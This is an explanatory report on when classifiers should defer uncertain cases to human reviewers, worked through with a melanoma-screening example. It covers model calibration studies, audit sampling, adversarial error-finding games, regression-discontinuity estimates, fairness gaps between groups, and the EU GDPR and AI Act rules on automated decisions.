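A language model's confidence can far exceed its accuracy. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They excluded 13 problems that already had solutions or had faulty statements. For the other 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. Even so, a rule that kept every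 problem with a forecast of 80% or more would have kept nine, of which the model solved three.

These were forecasts about future work, which may be harder to calibrate than confidence in a finished answer. The model also chose the problems itself, which favours problems that were harder than it expected. But models can be overconfident about finished answers too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its answers had a stated confidence of at least 90%, so a rule that defers answers below 80% would defer very few of them. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. It was close to calibrated in the audit's clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

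*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on an unusual task, identifying an author's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers, so moving the threshold can't make that confidence a reliable guide to which cases to defer.

Other models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875. Five models did worse, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the one human volunteer's 0.105. The newest models were not always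 the best calibrated.

All these tests used confidence that models stated in words, which can differ from the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier. But they show that a clinic can't assume a model is well calibrated just because it is recent or accurate. The clinic has to measure calibration on its own cases, including those the classifier keeps.

### What a random audit can find

The most direct way to look for confident errors is to check a random sample of kept cases. Suppose the clinic keeps 900 of 1,000 photographs and the classifier is right on 98% of them, so 18 are wrong. If the clinic audits 45 (5%), it will find 0.9 errors on average. Each error has a 95% chance of being outside the sample, so the chance of finding none is about:

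0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40

A clean audit of this size is therefore weak evidence. Even if the classifier had misclassified 56 of the 900 photographs (6.2%), about one audit in 20 would find no errors. The clinic would have to audit 137 photographs, more than the 100 it defers, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 18 errors.

This assumes that the auditor always knows the right answer. If she errs on 5% of the photographs, an audit of 45 will contain about 0.9 classifier errors and 2.2 auditor errors. Most disagreements between her and the classifier would be her mistakes, so the clinic needs another opinion or a biopsy result before it counts a disagreement as a classifier error.

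Rare classes make random audits much less efficient. Attenberg and colleagues consider a filter that is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, when one page in 1,000 is hateful. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 are hateful, and the filter misses about one of them. Someone who checked all 20,000 to find that page would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the filter had flagged.

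### What weighted sampling changes

The clinic can also sample some kinds of photograph more heavily than others. Suppose the 900 kept photographs fall into three groups:

| Group | Photographs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.95 | 150 | 10 |
| Confidence above 0.95, common lesions | 700 | 2 |
| Confidence above 0.95, uncommon lesions | 50 | 6 |

Here are three ways to choose 45 of them:

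| Sample | Average errors found | Average errors found with confidence above 0.95 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly at random | 0.9 | 0.4 | About 40% |
| 30 below 0.95 and 15 above | 2.2 | 0.2 | About 8% |
| 10 below 0.95, 10 common above, 25 uncommon above | 3.7 | 3.0 | Below 1% |

Concentrating on the less confident answers finds more errors overall but fewer of those the classifier made with high confidence. The third sample finds both kinds, but only because the clinic suspected the right group. The clinic should keep part of every audit random in case the classifier has a weakness it hasn't thought of.

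Estimating the overall error rate from a weighted sample also requires a correction. In the second sample, each photograph with a confidence below 0.95 represents five photographs, and each one above represents 50. If the audit finds two errors below 0.95 and none above, the estimate is 2 × 5 = 10 errors among the 900, or 1.1%. Without the correction, it would be 2 out of 45, or 4.4%. A single error above 0.95 would add 50 to the estimated total, so the estimated rate is slightly less precise than one from an even sample, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points instead of 2.0. However, the weighted sample finds more than twice as many errors.

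### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to search for pages that would fool a classifier. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents a page. Their first designs worked poorly. Participants had to wait for human judges to learn whether they had succeeded, and they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then showed participants the classifier's answer immediately and made a separate task of finding offensive pages that it classified as harmless.

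They compared the players' submissions with an audit that took equal numbers of pages from each range of confidence. For hate speech, the classifier had misclassified 27% of the pages that players submitted, compared with 9% of the audited pages. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had labelled the page harmless with 100% confidence. The errors also seemed to form coherent groups, so they could help developers identify whole types of page that the classifier missed.

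The comparison probably overstates how efficient the game was. Players could see the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the 27% doesn't count pages they tried and discarded. The comparison also doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, which would require a sample where each case's chance of being selected is known. A clinic could adapt the game to melanoma by paying doctors to search its archive for photographs that the classifier gets confidently wrong, using later biopsy results to check its answers.

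Another way to check more cases is to have a second model judge all of them and use a small human audit to correct its estimate of the error rate. Suppose the second model marks 40 of the 900 kept answers as wrong (4.4%). Dermatologists check a random 90, including four the model marked as wrong, and find two errors. In that sample the model's rate was 2.2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 900 is 2.2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested several similar corrections. With a substantially biased judge, confidence intervals without a correction never contained the true value, while those from the better methods contained it about as often as intended. The correction still depends on the human sample, so if both models miss the same rare melanomas and none are in the 90 photographs, the estimate will not account for them.

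### When only deferred cases have labels

Without an audit, the clinic also gets a misleading dataset. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 photographs show melanomas, and 30 of these are among the 100 the classifier defers. If a dermatologist labels only the deferred photographs, melanomas make up 30% of the labelled photographs but 5% of all photographs. A classifier retrained on those labels would learn a melanoma rate that is far too high, and the labels would not correct any of the original classifier's confident errors. The clinic could add the kept photographs with the classifier's own answers as labels, but the new training data would then include the 18 wrong answers.

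Testing on deferred cases can be just as misleading. Suppose a new version of the classifier gets 15 more of the deferred photographs right but makes 18 more errors on the ones it keeps. Only the deferred photographs have labels, so the test shows an improvement. But a dermatologist decides those photographs anyway, and nobody checks the ones the classifier keeps.

Giving some labelled cases more weight can't solve this if kept cases have no chance of getting a label. A random audit gives every kept case that chance. If the clinic audits 45 of the 900 kept photographs, it can count each audited photograph 20 times and each deferred photograph once to represent all 1,000. The 45 photographs are too few to reveal much about rare errors, but the clinic can combine audits from many months if it records each photograph's chance of selection.

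### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

If the clinic has the classifier's unused answers on deferred cases, it can compare them directly with the dermatologist's. Sometimes these answers aren't available. A company may refuse to give them to an outside auditor, or a hospital may want to know what changed when it let a model decide cases that doctors used to decide. Palomba and colleagues show how to estimate the effect of deferring at the threshold without these answers, using a method called regression discontinuity.

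The method compares cases whose reject scores are almost the same but fall on different sides of the threshold. Suppose the system defers the 200 photographs just above the threshold to the dermatologist, who is right on 84% of them, and keeps the 200 just below it, where the classifier is right on 76%. If the two sets are otherwise alike, deferring raises accuracy at the threshold by about 8 percentage points. In practice, the method fits a line to the results on each side, giving the most weight to the cases closest to the threshold, and measures the gap between the lines there.

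This requires correct labels for cases on both sides of the cutoff, so the clinic still has to check some kept photographs. It also assumes that neither party's expected accuracy would jump at the cutoff. The clinic can find evidence against this assumption but can't prove it. For example, if the clinic also orders a magnified image for every deferred photograph, the gap measures the combined effect of the dermatologist and the image.

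The estimates can be imprecise. In the example with 200 photographs on each side, the 95% margin of error is almost 8 points, so the gain is barely distinguishable from zero. Palomba and colleagues found clear results on artificial data, where deferring at the threshold lowered accuracy by 35.6 points at 20% coverage and raised it by 48.5 points at 60%. On real data, many effects were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small. One exception was hate speech at 90% coverage, where deferring raised accuracy at the threshold by 34.8 points.

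A positive effect suggests that the clinic should defer more cases, and a negative one that it should defer fewer. If nothing else limits deferral, the effect is about zero at the best threshold, because the classifier and the reviewer are equally accurate there. Deferral can still be useful when the effect is near zero, since the dermatologist may be 30 points better on cases that are much harder for the classifier. Only an audit of high-confidence cases can show how often the classifier calls a melanoma benign with a confidence of 0.97, because the comparison covers only cases near the threshold.

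### Why withholding doubtful answers can widen gaps between groups

When a classifier rejects uncertain cases, its average accuracy on the rest usually rises, but the benefit may not reach every group. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%. In the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier rejected more cases.

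The reason is that a threshold removes uncertain answers whether they are right or wrong. In this invented example, the classifier is often confidently wrong about a small group:

| | Large group (900) | Small group (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 800 | 20 |
| Confident and wrong | 15 | 40 |
| Unsure and right | 40 | 25 |
| Unsure and wrong | 45 | 15 |
| Accuracy on all cases | 93% | 45% |
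| Accuracy on kept cases | 98% | 33% |

Overall accuracy on kept cases rises from 88.5% to 93.7%, so the overall figure doesn't show the drop in the small group. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, rejecting more cases steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below.

The study also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. Training for similar accuracy across groups largely fixed this, and passing cases on then helped every group, but this training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. The experiments also had no reviewer, so they don't show how accurate final decisions would be for people whose cases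 the classifier passed on.

Palomba and colleagues measured how deferring chest X-rays to an actual reviewer affected accuracy. Deferring improved accuracy on the deferred cases by up to 26.2 points for men, while the estimated gains for women were smaller and not distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that deferring benefits men but not women, although their estimates don't rule out a benefit for women.

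### How two fairer parts can make a less fair system

Mozannar and Sontag tested fairness on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They used a language model to identify tweets in African-American English, then measured how often each system flagged harmless tweets. The classifier's false positive rate differed by 0.226 between African-American English and other tweets. For a simulated reviewer who gave the correct label 90% of the time and otherwise guessed, the gap was 0.03. When the system chose between the classifier and the reviewer by comparing their confidences, the gap was 0.449, almost twice the classifier's.

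They don't give the separate rates that would explain this result, but an invented example shows how it can happen. Groups A and B each have 1,000 harmless posts. The reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts she sees from each group. Most of the classifier's wrong flags are confident for group A but uncertain for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 500 flagged | 270 flagged | 0.23 |
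| Reviewer alone | 50 flagged | 50 flagged | 0 |
| Wrong flags the system keeps | 480 | 30 | |
| Harmless posts it defers | 40 | 300 | |
| Deferred posts the reviewer flags | 2 | 15 | |
| Whole system | 482 flagged | 45 flagged | 0.44 |

Both groups have fewer wrong flags than under the classifier alone, but nearly all the benefit goes to group B. The reviewer treats the groups equally but sees few of the posts that the classifier gets wrong in group A.

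In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, the simulated reviewer was worse on tweets that were not in African-American English. The reviewer's own gap rose to 0.084, but the combined gap fell to about 0.15. The smaller combined gap probably didn't help users of African-American English, since a reviewer can narrow the gap by wrongly flagging more of the other tweets. The combined system was also less accurate, at 90.6% instead of 93.2%.

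With the first reviewer (0.294), joint training gave a smaller gap than comparing confidences did, but with this reviewer (0.231) it gave a larger one. Madras and colleagues had found that a deferring model could counteract a biased reviewer when its training objective included fairness. Without such an objective, there is no reason to expect the most accurate combination to be the fairest. An organisation therefore has to measure each group's error rates on the system's final decisions, which requires correct labels for the cases the classifier keeps.

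### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This matters most for the cases the classifier keeps, because no person takes part in those decisions. A "benign" label that ends a patient's referral could well have a significant effect on the patient.

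The article allows these decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, also require either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case.

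Passing a case to a person takes it outside Article 22 only if that person decides it. Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorsed in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If a person audits 45 of the 900 kept photographs, the classifier still decides the other 855 alone. The right to contest a decision is a poor way to find missed melanomas, because a patient with a reassuring diagnosis has little reason to object.

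Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice unexpected behaviour, resist relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. It doesn't generally require a person to review every decision, so a system that decides some cases itself can comply. But overseers who see only deferred cases will find it hard to notice unexpected behaviour in the rest, and a regular audit of kept cases would help.

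These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The second group included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

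When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A deferral rule that sent only the doubtful matches to people would not meet this requirement.
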